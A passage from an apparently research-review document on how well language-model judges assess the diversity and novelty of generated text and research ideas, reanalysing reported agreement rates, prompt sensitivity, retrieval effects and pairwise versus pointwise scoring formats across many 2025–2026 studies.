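Readers' opinions gave the measure less support. On the structural measure, stories from a model trained with *CreativeInstruct* scored 0.55, and stories from the ordinary version of the same model scored 0.37. In a separate test with 50 prompts, three annotators compared sets of five stories from each model side by side. They found the trained model's set more diverse 57% of the time, which is not significantly different from half. The annotators agreed less about diversity (kappa 0.42) than about creativity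 (0.72). Sahu and colleagues suggest that each annotator gave weight to different kinds of variety. Readers may therefore find a large gain in measured plot diversity hard to notice, or it may not be what they mean by "diverse".

### Which model gives more varied answers?

A judge can also compare two whole sets without sorting either one. *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) used this format to evaluate DQO, a training method that rewards answers whose embeddings are spread out. DQO sometimes led the model to pad correct answers with irrelevant text. For each of 18 prompts, people and GPT-4o mini compared four answers from the DQO model with four from an ordinarily trained one, and gave a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly they considered the DQO set more diverse.

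The paper calls the human and judge scores "highly correlated". It prints all 18 pairs of scores, five from each of three tasks and three from a fourth, and their correlation works out at 0.41. With so few prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.07 to 0.74, so the data are compatible with no correlation.

Agreement about the winner is much higher, but it is weak evidence of the judge's reliability. The judge favoured DQO on 16 of the 18 prompts, and people favoured it on those 16 and one more. A judge that always named DQO would have matched people on 17 prompts. The scores do support the paper's main claim, that people find DQO's answers more varied, but they don't show that GPT-4o mini can identify the prompts where the difference is large.

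The judge's instructions didn't define diversity, and its explanations suggest that it often counted surface features. It praised one set of answers for its "markdown-like formatting". In another comparison, it gave a set of stories a diversity score of 0.8 while noting that they varied mainly in the characters' names and professions. Under *NoveltyBench*'s rule, differences in names don't count.

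### When several answers are equally good

A model that gives varied answers is useful only if the answers are also good, so judges often have to score quality alongside diversity. An unusual answer should not score lower when people consider it as good as the usual one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected unusually detailed human ratings and preferences. For 50 open-ended requests, they obtained 25 ratings of each of 750 answers and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. The ratings measure quality, not diversity.

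GPT-4o's scores correlated with the human preferences at only 0.24 across all 500 pairs. For the 300 pairs that people rated most similar in quality, the correlation was 0.18, a drop that could be chance. A much simpler score, based on how predictable each answer was to the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, did better across all pairs, with a correlation of 0.43. That correlation fell to 0.25 both for the 300 most similar pairs and for the 300 on which annotators disagreed most. Most other models and scoring methods showed the same pattern.

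Jiang and colleagues conclude that judges' scores match human scores less closely when answers are close in quality or people disagree. Some decline would occur even if the judges' errors stayed the same size, because similar answers get similar human scores, which leaves little variation to predict. Selecting pairs on which people disagree has much the same effect, because their average preference is then close to neutral.

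The result still matters to anyone using such scores to choose among varied answers. A judge should give equally good answers nearly equal scores. If it doesn't, a training procedure that adds a quality score to a diversity bonus may steadily favour one kind of good answer and cancel some of the bonus.

### Why grouping may be easier than rating novelty

A judge can decide whether two proofs both use coordinates from the proofs alone, but to decide whether either is new, it needs to know what other people have written. Grouping answers also avoids the problem of choosing a level on a scale, which made judges' novelty scores cluster around the same few values. Prompt writers can also list differences to ignore, as Lee and colleagues did, but it's hard to list what is already familiar.

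*One Model, Many Modes* offers some indirect support for this. Chen and colleagues compared a judge with embedding and n-gram measures on 5,809 sets of ten answers. For diversity, the three kinds of measure correlated moderately, at 0.39 to 0.65 across all the sets and 0.43 to 0.61 among sets written for the same prompt. For novelty, they agreed on which prompts drew novel answers but much less on which of ten answers to one prompt was the most novel. The comparison used no human labels, so the agreement about diversity could come from a shared error. Novelty verdicts also seem sensitive to the judge's settings, which changed them considerably in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026).

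*What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which studies how varied models' factual claims are, is one of the few papers to compare a model judge's ratings of whole groups with people's. Two annotators rated how well the claims in each of 100 groups belonged together, and their ratings correlated at only 0.44. They then discussed the cases, and a third person broke ties. The judge's ratings correlated with the settled ones at 0.68, but this may be too high because the researchers developed the judge's prompts to match those ratings. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), which has GPT-4o group solutions by their reasoning, reports how well model judges agree with each other, which cannot reveal errors they share.

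Lee and colleagues' 85% is not directly comparable with the 61% that the best prompted judge reached when choosing the more novel of two scientific hypotheses. The mathematics pairs came from problems selected to include clear cases of both kinds, while the hypotheses all answered the same puzzle and could differ by a single point on one scientist's scale. The gap between the two scores therefore doesn't show how much easier grouping is. A fair comparison would have the same people and the same judge sort one set of answers into groups and also rank them by novelty.

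All the labelled answers also came from models that had not been trained against the judge being tested. When Lee and colleagues used one judge's grouping as a reward, that judge's count of approaches held up much better than a second judge's. A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers may therefore not last once a model is trained on its verdicts.

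## Same ideas, different question: how stable are verdicts on novelty?

Studies that compare a judge with people usually use one prompt and report one agreement rate. That rate describes the judge only if a slightly different prompt would have produced much the same verdicts. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht and colleagues tested whether this holds for judges of novelty by giving the same judges the same research ideas and changing one feature of the set-up at a time.

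### Ideas that reviewers agreed about

The ideas come from papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. Claude Opus 4.6 picked out the passages in which reviewers affirmed or disputed a paper's originality, and an annotator who checked 50 of them agreed with it on 47. A paper entered the novel group if most of its reviewers praised its originality and none disputed it, the conference accepted it, and its average rating was in the top tenth of its research area. Papers in the less novel group met the opposite of every condition. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. Opus 4.6 then removed the experimental results from each abstract, and the remaining text served as the idea.

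Sternlicht and colleagues built two sets of 154 pairs, with both ideas in each pair coming from the same research area. In the human-only set, a novel idea is paired with a less novel one from another paper. In the mixed set, the same novel ideas are paired with ideas written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was given only the name of the area and asked for a novel idea. The researchers didn't label these generated ideas individually, but assumed that each was less novel than the human idea it was paired with.

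The six judges were GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. Their training data ends before the submission deadline, so they cannot have seen the reviews. In the reference configuration, the prompt tells the judge to act as a senior reviewer, defines novelty, and warns against crediting ideas that simply combine common methods. The judge reasons at length but cannot search the literature. It compares each pair six times, three times in each order, and the idea with more votes wins. An even split is a tie, which counts as an error in the accuracy figures below unless stated otherwise.

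### One sentence about reviewers

Two of the alternative prompts are much shorter than the reference. The first tells the judge that reviewers at a top conference found only one of the two ideas novel, and asks which one. The second leaves out the reviewers and asks which idea is novel. Accuracy on the mixed pairs was as follows:

| Judge | Reference prompt | "Which was judged novel?" | "Which is novel?" |
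|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78% | 94% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76% | 82% | 76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63% | 79% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86% | 100% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63% | 92% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 60% | 36% |

When the sentence was removed, GPT-5.4's score fell by 52.6 points and its verdict changed on 55.8% of the pairs (86 of 154). Ties can account for at most 19 of these changes, so on at least 67 pairs it switched from one idea to the other. For comparison, *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two equivalent prompts on general questions, and the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

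GPT-5.4's 41% is consistent with guessing, because about 10% of the pairs were ties and it was right on 45% of the rest. When Sternlicht and colleagues rewrote every idea as a short research plan with a purpose and a mechanism, accuracy with the second prompt fell to 22%. Unless more than half of the pairs were ties, GPT-5.4 chose the generated idea more often than the human one.

Random variation between calls can't explain changes this large, because each verdict already combines six calls. The new wording changes the judge's bias.

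On the human-only pairs, GPT-5.4 lost only 7 points after the same edit, while Opus 4.6 lost 21. A researcher who tested both judges only on these pairs would have concluded that GPT-5.4 was steadier, but on the mixed pairs it lost almost twice as much as Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 also lost 21 points on the human-only pairs when the ideas were written as research plans instead of abstracts.

Some of the lost accuracy comes from ties rather than wrong choices. Opus 4.6 rarely tied under the reference prompt, but it tied on just over 35% of the human-only pairs when asked "Which is novel?". Sonnet 4.5 tied on more than half of the mixed pairs under two of the prompts. How a researcher counts ties can reverse a result. For Opus 4.5 on the mixed pairs, switching from the reference prompt to "Which is novel?" lowers accuracy from 63% to 58% if ties count as errors, but raises it from 72% to 77% if they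 count as half right.

Another edit deleted the warnings from the reference prompt, including the one about stringing common methods together. This lowered every judge's accuracy on the mixed pairs by 5 to 13 points, counting ties as half right. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that generated ideas are more often combinations of common methods.

The same deletion had mixed effects when the judges saw one idea at a time and had to call it novel or not. On the mixed set, GPT-5.4's macro-F1 rose from 70.5 to 77.5, while Opus 4.5's fell from 78.4 to 70.3. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two kinds of idea, and random guessing scores about 50. The results may have differed because GPT-5.4 was too strict under the reference prompt. Its F1 scores there fit only one set of counts, in which it rejected all 154 generated ideas and 84 of the 154 novel ones. A more lenient prompt helps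 a judge this strict, but probably harms one that already accepts too many weak ideas.

### What a changed verdict proves

Sternlicht and colleagues argue that their evidence of instability doesn't depend on the labels. If a judge prefers idea A under one prompt and idea B under another, at least one verdict is wrong, whichever idea is more novel. This holds if both prompts mean the same thing. But "Which was judged novel?" calls for a prediction about reviewers, who can be mistaken, so a judge could in principle be right to pick one idea as more novel and the other as the one reviewers judged novel. That is unlikely to explain 86 changes out of 154, and people who build judges use the two wordings for the same purpose.

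The labels matter more for deciding which prompt is better. They rest on the assumption that the generated ideas are less novel than the human ones, whereas Si and colleagues' reviewers rated a model's ideas as more novel. The comparison here is different, because the human ideas come from some of the best-rated papers at ICLR, and the generated ideas came from a single request, with no literature search or selection.

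To test the assumption, a computer science professor compared 30 pairs without being told which ideas a model had written. The sample included all 21 mixed pairs that Opus 4.6 had failed to get right under the reference prompt, 4 of its errors on ideas by GPT-5.4, and 5 pairs it had got right. The professor chose the human idea every time and judged none of the generated ideas novel. Every label in the mixed set therefore matches the judgement of either Opus 4.6 or the professor. But this is one person's opinion, and the professor followed the same instructions as the judges, including the warning about combinations of common methods. Someone who knows the field may also recognise a generated idea by its vagueness.

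A more serious problem is that these labels barely separate novelty from quality. Every novel idea comes from an accepted paper with high ratings, and every less novel human idea comes from a rejected one with low ratings. In *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, Liu and Zhai (2026) took papers from ICLR 2022 and 2023 that reviewers agreed were high or low in novelty, and asked GPT-5 mini to estimate each paper's chance of acceptance from its title and abstract. The model gave an accepted paper a higher chance than a rejected one in 86.5% of possible pairs. In the human-only set, the three GPT judges were right on about 83% of pairs under the reference prompt. A judge might therefore reach that level by recognising strong papers, without assessing novelty at all. Removing the results from the abstracts removes some clues to quality, but probably not all.

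The best configurations did well on these labels. Opus 4.6 chose the human idea in all 154 mixed pairs when asked which one reviewers had judged novel, and in 96% after the ideas were turned into research plans. On the human-only pairs, the best results were about 86%. When judging one idea at a time, Opus 4.6 reached a macro-F1 of 92.5 on the mixed set and 81.2 on the human-only set, both with a prompt that didn't define novelty.

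The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because telling a judge that conference reviewers approved of one idea may lead it to look for the text that resembles a real paper. Rewriting the ideas removes differences in style but doesn't make a vague idea specific. The judges also did worse on ideas from some other generators, and a few fell below chance. Ideas from GPT-5 misled them about as much as ideas from the newer GPT-5.4. The labels are less certain for stronger generators, though, since more of their ideas may actually be novel.

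### More reasoning, more reading and specialised checkers

Reducing the judges' reasoning effort from high to low usually made little difference to how well they judged novelty, and lowered their scores by at most 7 points. GPT-5.4's macro-F1 rose by 6 points when it judged single ideas.

To test retrieval, Sternlicht and colleagues gave the judge five abstracts of related papers with each idea. Most judges gained little or nothing, and the largest gain was about 16 points, for Opus 4.5 on the mixed pairs. A stronger search didn't help much either. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model with a large reasoning budget and unlimited web searches, reached a macro-F1 of 78 on single ideas from the mixed set. It scored 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 did with the five abstracts, and cost ten times as much.

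These tests may understate how much searching can help. To keep the judges from finding the paper under review, the searches excluded everything published after 1 March 2025, more than six months before the submission deadline. The field moves quickly, so the most relevant earlier work may well have appeared in those months.

Two specialised checkers did worse than a plain prompt. Idea Novelty Checker retrieves papers, filters and ranks them, and compares the idea with the best matches. The checker from AI Scientist, a system that automates research, searches the literature repeatedly until it reaches a verdict. Whether run on Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, both scored 8 to 29 macro-F1 points lower than the cheapest prompt on the same model. The difference in cost was largest for Opus 4.6 on the human-only ideas, where AI Scientist's checker cost $77.91, 32 times the $2.43 for the cheapest prompt.

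The two systems erred in opposite directions. The F1 scores for GPT-5.4 on the mixed set imply that AI Scientist's checker accepted 23 of the 154 novel ideas and none of the generated ones, while Idea Novelty Checker accepted 142 of the novel ideas but also 117 of the generated ones. Part of the problem may therefore be that one system is too strict and the other too lenient, which a few labelled examples could help to correct. Because both systems give only a yes or no, these results don't show whether they can rank ideas well.

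### How retrieved papers mislead a judge

On single ideas from the mixed set, retrieval turned 22 of GPT-5.4's correct verdicts into errors. The published scores imply that it also corrected 25 errors, so the small net gain came from many changes in both directions. Sternlicht and colleagues examined ten of the new errors, all cases in which the model was right in all three calls without the retrieved papers and wrong in all three with them.

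In five of these cases, the papers led GPT-5.4 to reject a novel idea. One idea combined two mathematical tools for measuring the distance between probability distributions. Without retrieval, GPT-5.4 identified both tools as existing work but judged the combination new, as the reviewers had. The search then returned one paper on each tool, and GPT-5.4 rejected the idea as a direct combination of the two. In other cases, GPT-5.4 treated the rest of an idea as a minor extension because a single paper had a similar headline.

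The other five errors went in the opposite direction. One generated idea proposed learning representations of taste and smell from images, language, sound and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 had rejected it as a broad combination of known parts, but judged it novel when given five related papers, none of which covered the whole idea. The model had relied on those papers instead of its prior knowledge of the field. The prompt probably encouraged this, because the retrieval version defined novelty relative to "the provided related work".

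*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that write peer reviews, gives a general reason for errors of this second kind. Calling an idea old requires a specific earlier paper, but calling it new looks well supported whenever the search finds no close match, so a poor search makes ideas look newer. This asymmetry also affects human reviewers.

### Changing the literature instead of the question

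A judge that gave every idea the same score would be perfectly stable but useless. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) therefore argues for two tests: whether the verdict stays the same when an edit leaves the judged quality unchanged, and whether it changes when an edit alters that quality. Judges of general text did much better on the first test than on the second.

Liu and Zhai apply the second test to novelty without using any human labels. They keep a paper fixed and change the pool of earlier work with which a system compares it. Three rules, which they call axioms, state how the score should respond:

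- Redundancy: the score should fall as the pool covers more of the paper's content.
- Relevance: the score should rise as the pool becomes less relevant to the paper.
- Temporality: the score should fall as the pool moves later in time.

They tested ten systems, most of them on 1,000 papers from ten areas of AI research. The table shows, for four of these systems, the share of papers whose score moved in the right direction. A score that moved at random would be right about half the time, and a score that didn't move counts as a failure.

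| Change to the pool | Embedding distance | AI Scientist judge | NovaScore | RAG-Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add an exact copy of the paper | 100% | 70% | 73% | 28% |
| Add a paraphrase of the paper | 99% | 73% | 49% | 26% |
| Scatter a quarter of its claims, reworded, among other papers | 66% | 50% | 43% | 24% |
| Replace the pool with papers from a distant field | 100% | 89% | 46% | 29% |
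| Replace the newest earlier papers with later ones | 42% | 40% | 31% | 17% |

The first system measures the distance between a paper's embedding and the nearest one in the pool, without using a judge, and it easily finds copies and paraphrases. The AI Scientist judge, an earlier version of the checker discussed above, reads the papers it retrieves. NovaScore splits a paper into separate claims and checks whether the pool already contains each one. RAG-Novelty prompts a model for a score from 1 to 10, but gives it only the average similarity and average date of the retrieved papers. Adding an exact copy of a paper to the pool did not change RAG-Novelty's score for 53% of the papers.

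RAG-Novelty was apparently judging the quality of the abstract, but an ordinary comparison with reviewers would not have shown this. On papers that reviewers agreed were high or low in technical novelty, its scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with theirs, while no other system exceeded 0.18. However, almost all of these papers were either high in novelty and accepted or low in novelty and rejected, and among the accepted papers alone the correlation disappeared. Giving RAG-Novelty the retrieval summary of a random other paper also barely changed the overall correlation, which was then 0.68.

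Judges can do better than the low scores in the table, which Liu and Zhai obtained with small and mostly older models. The AI Scientist judge ran on GPT-4o mini, NovaScore on GPT-5 nano and RAG-Novelty on GPT-5 mini. The design of the system also mattered. OpenNovelty used GPT-5 mini too, but it compares individual claims with individual papers and cites its evidence. On 100 papers it identified every exact copy, at least 96% of the paraphrases and about 77% of the cases in which the paper's claims had been scattered through the pool. It raised no false alarms on 99 unaltered pools. It used about half a million tokens per paper.

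No system reliably lowered a paper's score when the pool contained later work instead of the newest earlier work. This test is harder to interpret, because later papers don't necessarily repeat the paper's contribution. But the results were no better for the 22% of papers whose pool of later work included a paper that cited them.

Planted copies are also easier to find than real predecessors. Liu and Zhai collected 197 cases in which an ICLR reviewer disputed a paper's novelty by naming an earlier work. Adding that work to the pool lowered the embedding-based score in only 25% of cases and left it unchanged in the rest, because that score changes only if the added work becomes the nearest one. NovaScore fell in 47 cases and rose in 47.

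### Grades and written assessments

RINoBench tests whether a judge can grade an idea's novelty correctly. GPT-5.6 Luna's scores on it correlated only weakly with the reference scores. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built the benchmark from 1,381 submissions to ICLR 2022 and 2023 whose reviewers had given similar novelty scores. A model condensed each submission into a research idea. The judge receives the idea with the titles and abstracts of related papers, about 25 on average, and grades its novelty from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel).

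GPT-5, the best of seven models, had a macro-F1 of 17.2 out of 100, lower than the score of about 18.5 expected from picking one of the five grades at random. Its grades were off from the reference by 0.93 points on average, whereas giving every idea a 3 would have been off by 0.86. The models mostly answered 3 or 4, and none gave the lowest grade to any of the 15 test ideas that had it in the reference. Newer models did no better. *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026) tested six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and the highest macro-F1 was 17.1.

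The judges' written reasons looked much better than their grades. GPT-5 mentioned about 90% of the reviewers' points about what was already known and 86% of their points about what was new. It also made about as many other points, and a longer list is more likely to include the reviewers' points.

Schopf and colleagues infer that judge models' internal states contain more information about an idea's novelty than their grades do. They trained a simple classifier to predict the reference grade from an open model's internal state at the end of its reasoning. Its macro-F1 ranged from 20.0 to 25.2 across nine models, and it gave the extreme grades more often. The evidence is weak because these scores are only slightly above random guessing and the classifier had learned from 1,104 graded examples.

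Part of the disagreement may come from the reference grades. The ICLR reviewers scored the "novelty and significance" of whole papers, and Schopf and Färber averaged those scores and divided the range into five grades. But the judge applies a rubric in which a 1 means that every aspect of the idea already exists. Reviewers could give a paper low scores even if it doesn't meet that description.

*NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests written assessments instead of grades. Models read the novelty claims in the introductions of 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a language-processing conference, and write positive, neutral and negative comments. Without examples or retrieved papers, GPT-4o matched only 23% of the reviewers' points, and GPT-5 matched 16%.

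The effect of retrieved papers again depended on the model. One measure in *NovBench* compares the balance of positive, neutral and negative comments in a model's review with the balance in human reviews, where 1 is a perfect match. Retrieval raised GPT-5's score from 0.48 to 0.65 but lowered that of CycleReviewer-70B, a model trained on peer reviews, from 0.63 to 0.49. Most models also followed the paper's own claims less closely when they had retrieved papers to read. That is not necessarily a fault, because human reviewers, who tend to give an overall judgement instead of restating the introduction, followed those claims less closely than most of the models did.

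Wu and colleagues report that performance stayed stable when they altered the input in controlled ways. But average results can stay stable while individual verdicts change. Sternlicht and colleagues had their six judges compare ideas from a stronger and a weaker model of the same family. This is a common use of novelty judges, and there is no correct answer to check the verdicts against. Changing the prompt altered 13% to 25% of the GPT judges' verdicts, but most of the changes cancelled out, so the share of pairs won by the stronger model moved by at most about 7 percentage points. Running the same prompt again would probably have changed some of those verdicts too.

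The Claude judges changed 26% to 56% of their verdicts, and their averages were not always stable either. When Sonnet 4.5 compared Opus 4.5's ideas with its own, Opus 4.5 won 38% of the pairs under the reference prompt and 67% when the prompt asked which idea reviewers had judged novel. Ties did not count as wins, so fewer ties could explain part of the increase. Still, whether a researcher reported a modest result or a clear win for Opus 4.5 would have depended on which of these prompts they used.

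## Scoring one at a time, in pairs or in tournaments: experiments that compare formats

Changing the format, like changing the wording, can reverse a judge's verdict on novelty. To measure the effect of format, researchers have the same items judged in two or more formats and compare the results. Most of these experiments concern the general quality of answers or papers, but Bao and colleagues' test on pairs of hypotheses concerned novelty, as does a more detailed experiment on research questions.

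### Novelty: research questions scored alone and side by side

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, studied research questions because they are simpler to judge than full ideas, which also include a method. They had language models reconstruct the questions pursued in 746 published computer science papers. Six models then read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored the questions from 0 to 3 for originality, non-obviousness and how well they addressed a gap in earlier work.

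The judges scored each question twice, once on its own and once with the authors' question and the model's five shown together. In both formats, the model won if its best question scored higher than the authors'. The table shows the results for non-obviousness when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote the questions. In the combined rows, the model wins only if both judges prefer its question, and the authors win if either judge prefers theirs.

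| Judge | Format | Model wins | Tie | Authors win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Alone | 44.5% | 48.4% | 7.1% |
| Gemini | Side by side | 79.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek | Alone | 43.3% | 49.1% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek | Side by side | 53.3% | 39.2% | 7.5% |
| Combined | Alone | 27.2% | 59.1% | 13.7% |
| Combined | Side by side | 49.1% | 36.8% | 14.1% |

Almost all the ties that disappeared became wins for the model, partly because the model had five questions in each ranking and the authors had one. A judge that ranked six equally good questions at random would put one of the model's five first 83% of the time. Gemini's 79% therefore doesn't prove that it preferred GPT-5.5's typical question to the authors'.

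The side-by-side format did not help every model. When DeepSeek judged Qwen3-30B, the weakest of the six, ties fell by 10 percentage points, Qwen3-30B's wins fell slightly, and the authors' wins rose by 11 points.

Two experts then compared the authors' question with GPT-5.5's best one in 50 cases, without knowing which was which. The first expert found the authors' question less obvious in 78% of cases and the model's in 14%. For the second expert, the figures were 56% and 38%. Gemini favoured the model's question in 82% of the same cases, and DeepSeek in 52%. Gemini agreed with the first expert in 22% of cases and the second in 40%, while DeepSeek agreed with them in 28% and 34%. A coin toss would have matched each expert about 46% of the time. The side-by-side format had made the judges more decisive, but mostly in a direction that the experts rejected, so fewer ties can mean more bias.

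The size of the disagreement is less certain. The second expert preferred the authors' question by only 28 cases to 19, which could be chance, and the experts agreed with each other in just 60% of cases. The model also had the advantage of five tries in the judges' figures, whereas the experts compared only one of its questions with the authors'. The authors' questions came from highly cited papers and were worded by Gemini, which had access to what each paper had contributed, so the experts may have been responding to their quality as well as their non-obviousness.

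Bao and colleagues' result looks more favourable to comparisons, since all three judges assessed novelty more accurately when forced to choose between two hypotheses. But models had written both hypotheses in every pair, so a general preference for model-written text could not affect the choice. That preference can decide many cases when one candidate comes from a person's paper and the other from a model.

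### The narrowness that judges missed until asked

The experts said that many of the generated questions were narrow and stayed too close to the background papers. Sinhahajari and colleagues therefore asked the judges to score "source-boundedness", or how closely a question is tied to a single earlier paper, dataset or measurement. Gemini rated the authors' question as less source-bound in 82% of the 50 cases, and DeepSeek did so in 90%. The judges could recognise narrow questions but had not marked them down for novelty.

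Embedding distance, an automatic measure, would not have revealed the problem, because the authors' questions were closer to the background papers than the models' questions were.

Sinhahajari and colleagues argue that narrowness largely explains the experts' verdicts, because the judges' choices on source-boundedness matched the first expert's choices on non-obviousness in 72% to 76% of cases. They matched the second expert's choices in only 46% to 50%. Always choosing the authors' question would have matched the first expert in 78% of cases and the second in 56%, so the judges' verdicts on narrowness did not help to predict which individual questions the experts would prefer.

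On these scores, judging the questions side by side made the results worse for GPT-5.5. Across the whole benchmark, its questions lost on source-boundedness in 72% of cases when scored alone and 85% when scored side by side, even though the model again had five tries. The judges also scored whether a question merely asked for a diagnosis of some failure. They found no difference between the model's best question and the authors' in about 95% of cases when they saw questions one at a time, but the model lost in 53% of cases when they saw them side by side. Showing the questions together seems to strengthen whatever preference the scoring instructions bring out, whether or not it favours the model.

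A judge that overlooks narrowness may even give narrower questions higher scores. When Sinhahajari and colleagues removed some restrictive instructions from the prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote broader questions, but the questions' average originality score, with the same model as judge, fell from 2.39 to 1.90.

### General quality: how style affects direct comparisons

In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how comparing answers side by side affects a model's judgement, using a task where a program could check the correct verdict. They wrote 400 prompts with formatting instructions, such as using exactly three paragraphs, and produced pairs of answers that followed every instruction but differed in style. For example, one answer might be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. Four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters had to judge only how well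 the answers followed the instructions.

The correct verdict was always a tie. When the judges scored the two answers separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the answers directly, they called a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

Tripathi and colleagues also ran a test on real chatbot answers. They had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite the answer that a judge had ranked lower in one of the three styles, without changing its content. The judge then preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of direct comparisons, but in only 9% when it scored the answers separately.

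The 9% may not reflect better judgement, because a coarse scale also hides real improvements. Some rewrites may also have been better, since o3-mini was much stronger than most of the models that wrote the originals. A further test deals with the first objection. Tripathi and colleagues took answers that broke one, two or all three of the formatting instructions and made them more assertive. Direct comparison became much less accurate, especially when the answer broke only one or two instructions, while separate scoring stayed about as accurate.

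This weakness can also distort rankings of models. Rewriting the answers of the three lowest-ranked models in an assertive style moved those models sharply up a ranking based on comparisons, but much less up one based on separate scores. When judges assess novelty, an exotic setting or an impressive name for an ordinary method might have the same effect. Current judges may be less affected by such features than these four were.

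### General quality: five ways to review the same papers

*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) compares five review procedures on 232 papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference. The judge, GPT-4o mini, read only titles and abstracts. Novelty was one of four criteria in its instructions, so the results concern overall quality. Accuracy is the share of papers that the judge and the reviewers placed on the same side of a score of 6.

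| Procedure | Calls per paper | Rank correlation with reviewers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct rating from 1 to 10 | 1 | 0.42 | 42.2% |
| Rating beside three similar papers with known scores (anchors) | 1 | 0.37 | 41.8% |
| Rating five papers together | 0.2 | 0.39 (average of three runs) | Not reported |
| Elo, ten comparisons for each paper | 5 | 0.41 | 64.2% |
| Swiss tournament, eight rounds | 4 | 0.08 | 56.5% |

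Elo and direct rating ordered the papers about equally well. Elo looks far more accurate because the direct ratings were too high. About 97% of them fell between 6 and 8, so the judge "accepted" nearly every paper, while rejecting all of them would have been right 60% of the time. Huang and Zhou then moved each procedure's cut-off so that it rejected about the right share of papers. Agreement with the reviewers on which papers passed, measured by kappa, was 0.29 for a single direct rating and 0.23 for Elo. In practice, someone would have to estimate the right share, for example from papers people had already reviewed.

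They also tested which method does better with the same number of calls, a question that the statistics of noise and bias had left open. Averaging five direct ratings per paper raised the correlation from 0.40 to 0.48, compared with 0.41 for Elo. The difference could be chance, because with 232 papers it is uncertain by about 0.14 in either direction. A better way of turning the comparisons into scores, such as fitting a Bradley-Terry model, might also have raised the 0.41.

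The test on all 11,513 scored submissions provides stronger evidence. Three direct ratings per paper gave a correlation of 0.20, compared with 0.14 for Elo with 12.5 calls per paper and 0.11 for a Swiss tournament with seven. With corrected cut-offs, direct rating had a slightly higher kappa than Elo (0.11 against 0.08), and the difference was statistically significant. The correlations for direct rating and Elo were much lower than on the 232 papers, which Huang and Zhou had selected to cover the full range of scores. Most submissions are close to the borderline, and no procedure was more accurate than rejecting every paper.

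Of the 20 papers the Swiss tournament ranked highest among the 232, only 30% had scored 6 or more with reviewers, compared with 55% for Elo and the 40% expected from a random choice. Direct rating gave its highest score to 87 papers, and choosing 20 of these at random would yield about 61%. In theory, a Swiss tournament is good at finding the best few items, but it relies on the judge being right often enough for good papers to keep winning, and GPT-4o mini apparently wasn't. Bad luck may also have contributed, since the tournament came much closer to Elo on the full set.

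Rating papers in groups takes little compute but has two weaknesses. The judge gave higher scores to papers that came earlier in the prompt, even when the order was random. The results also depended on which papers were grouped together. When Huang and Zhou grouped papers that reviewers had rated almost equally, the correlation for a single run was at most 0.16, compared with 0.28 to 0.34 for random groups. The judge probably spread its scores within each group, even when the papers in it were all good or all bad.

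The anchors didn't stop the judge from overrating weak papers. One paper had received the lowest possible score from all three of its reviewers. The judge gave it a 7, even though the prompt included three similar papers with scores of 5, 3 and 3.

No procedure was best for every judge or every purpose. With Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, the Swiss tournament had the highest correlation of the five procedures, but it was only 0.14. Groups of five did best with the open model GPT-oss-120B. They also predicted citations best for the 126 papers with suitable data, with a correlation of 0.38, although the reviewers' own scores reached 0.57.

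### General quality: picking the best answer to one prompt

To pick the best of a few answers to one prompt, a judge often has to separate close pairs, which it can do less consistently when ranking thousands of papers. Landesberg's GPT-5 judge achieved only 21% of the possible gain when it chose among four answers, partly because of tied scores, even though its overall correlation with the reference scores was respectable. He therefore asked the same judge to compare answers directly.

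On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible gain achieved from 21% to 61%. The judge could often identify the better answer even when it had scored both equally. When it directly compared the answers in the 3,662 pairs that it had tied but whose reference scores differed, it nearly always chose one, and its choices were right 78.5% of the time.

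The advantage is less clear with four answers. Using an incomplete set of comparisons for 3,741 prompts, Landesberg found that adding up each answer's wins raised the share of the gain from 21% to 51%. But when he ran smaller tests that compared every answer with every other, separate scoring did better:

| Judge | Prompts | Separate scores | All six pairs | Tokens used by pairs, relative to scores |
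|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100 | 26% | 12% | 2.4 times |
| GPT-5 | 40 | 80% | 69% | 2.1 times |

Neither test is large, and the 40 prompts can't be typical, because GPT-5 scored 80% on them and 21% on the full benchmark. Still, comparisons could plausibly help less with four answers, because the judge was right on 94% of pairs when one answer was much better but on only 66% when the difference was small. If all four answers were close and the judge's errors were independent, the best answer would win all three of its comparisons only 29% of the time (0.66³).

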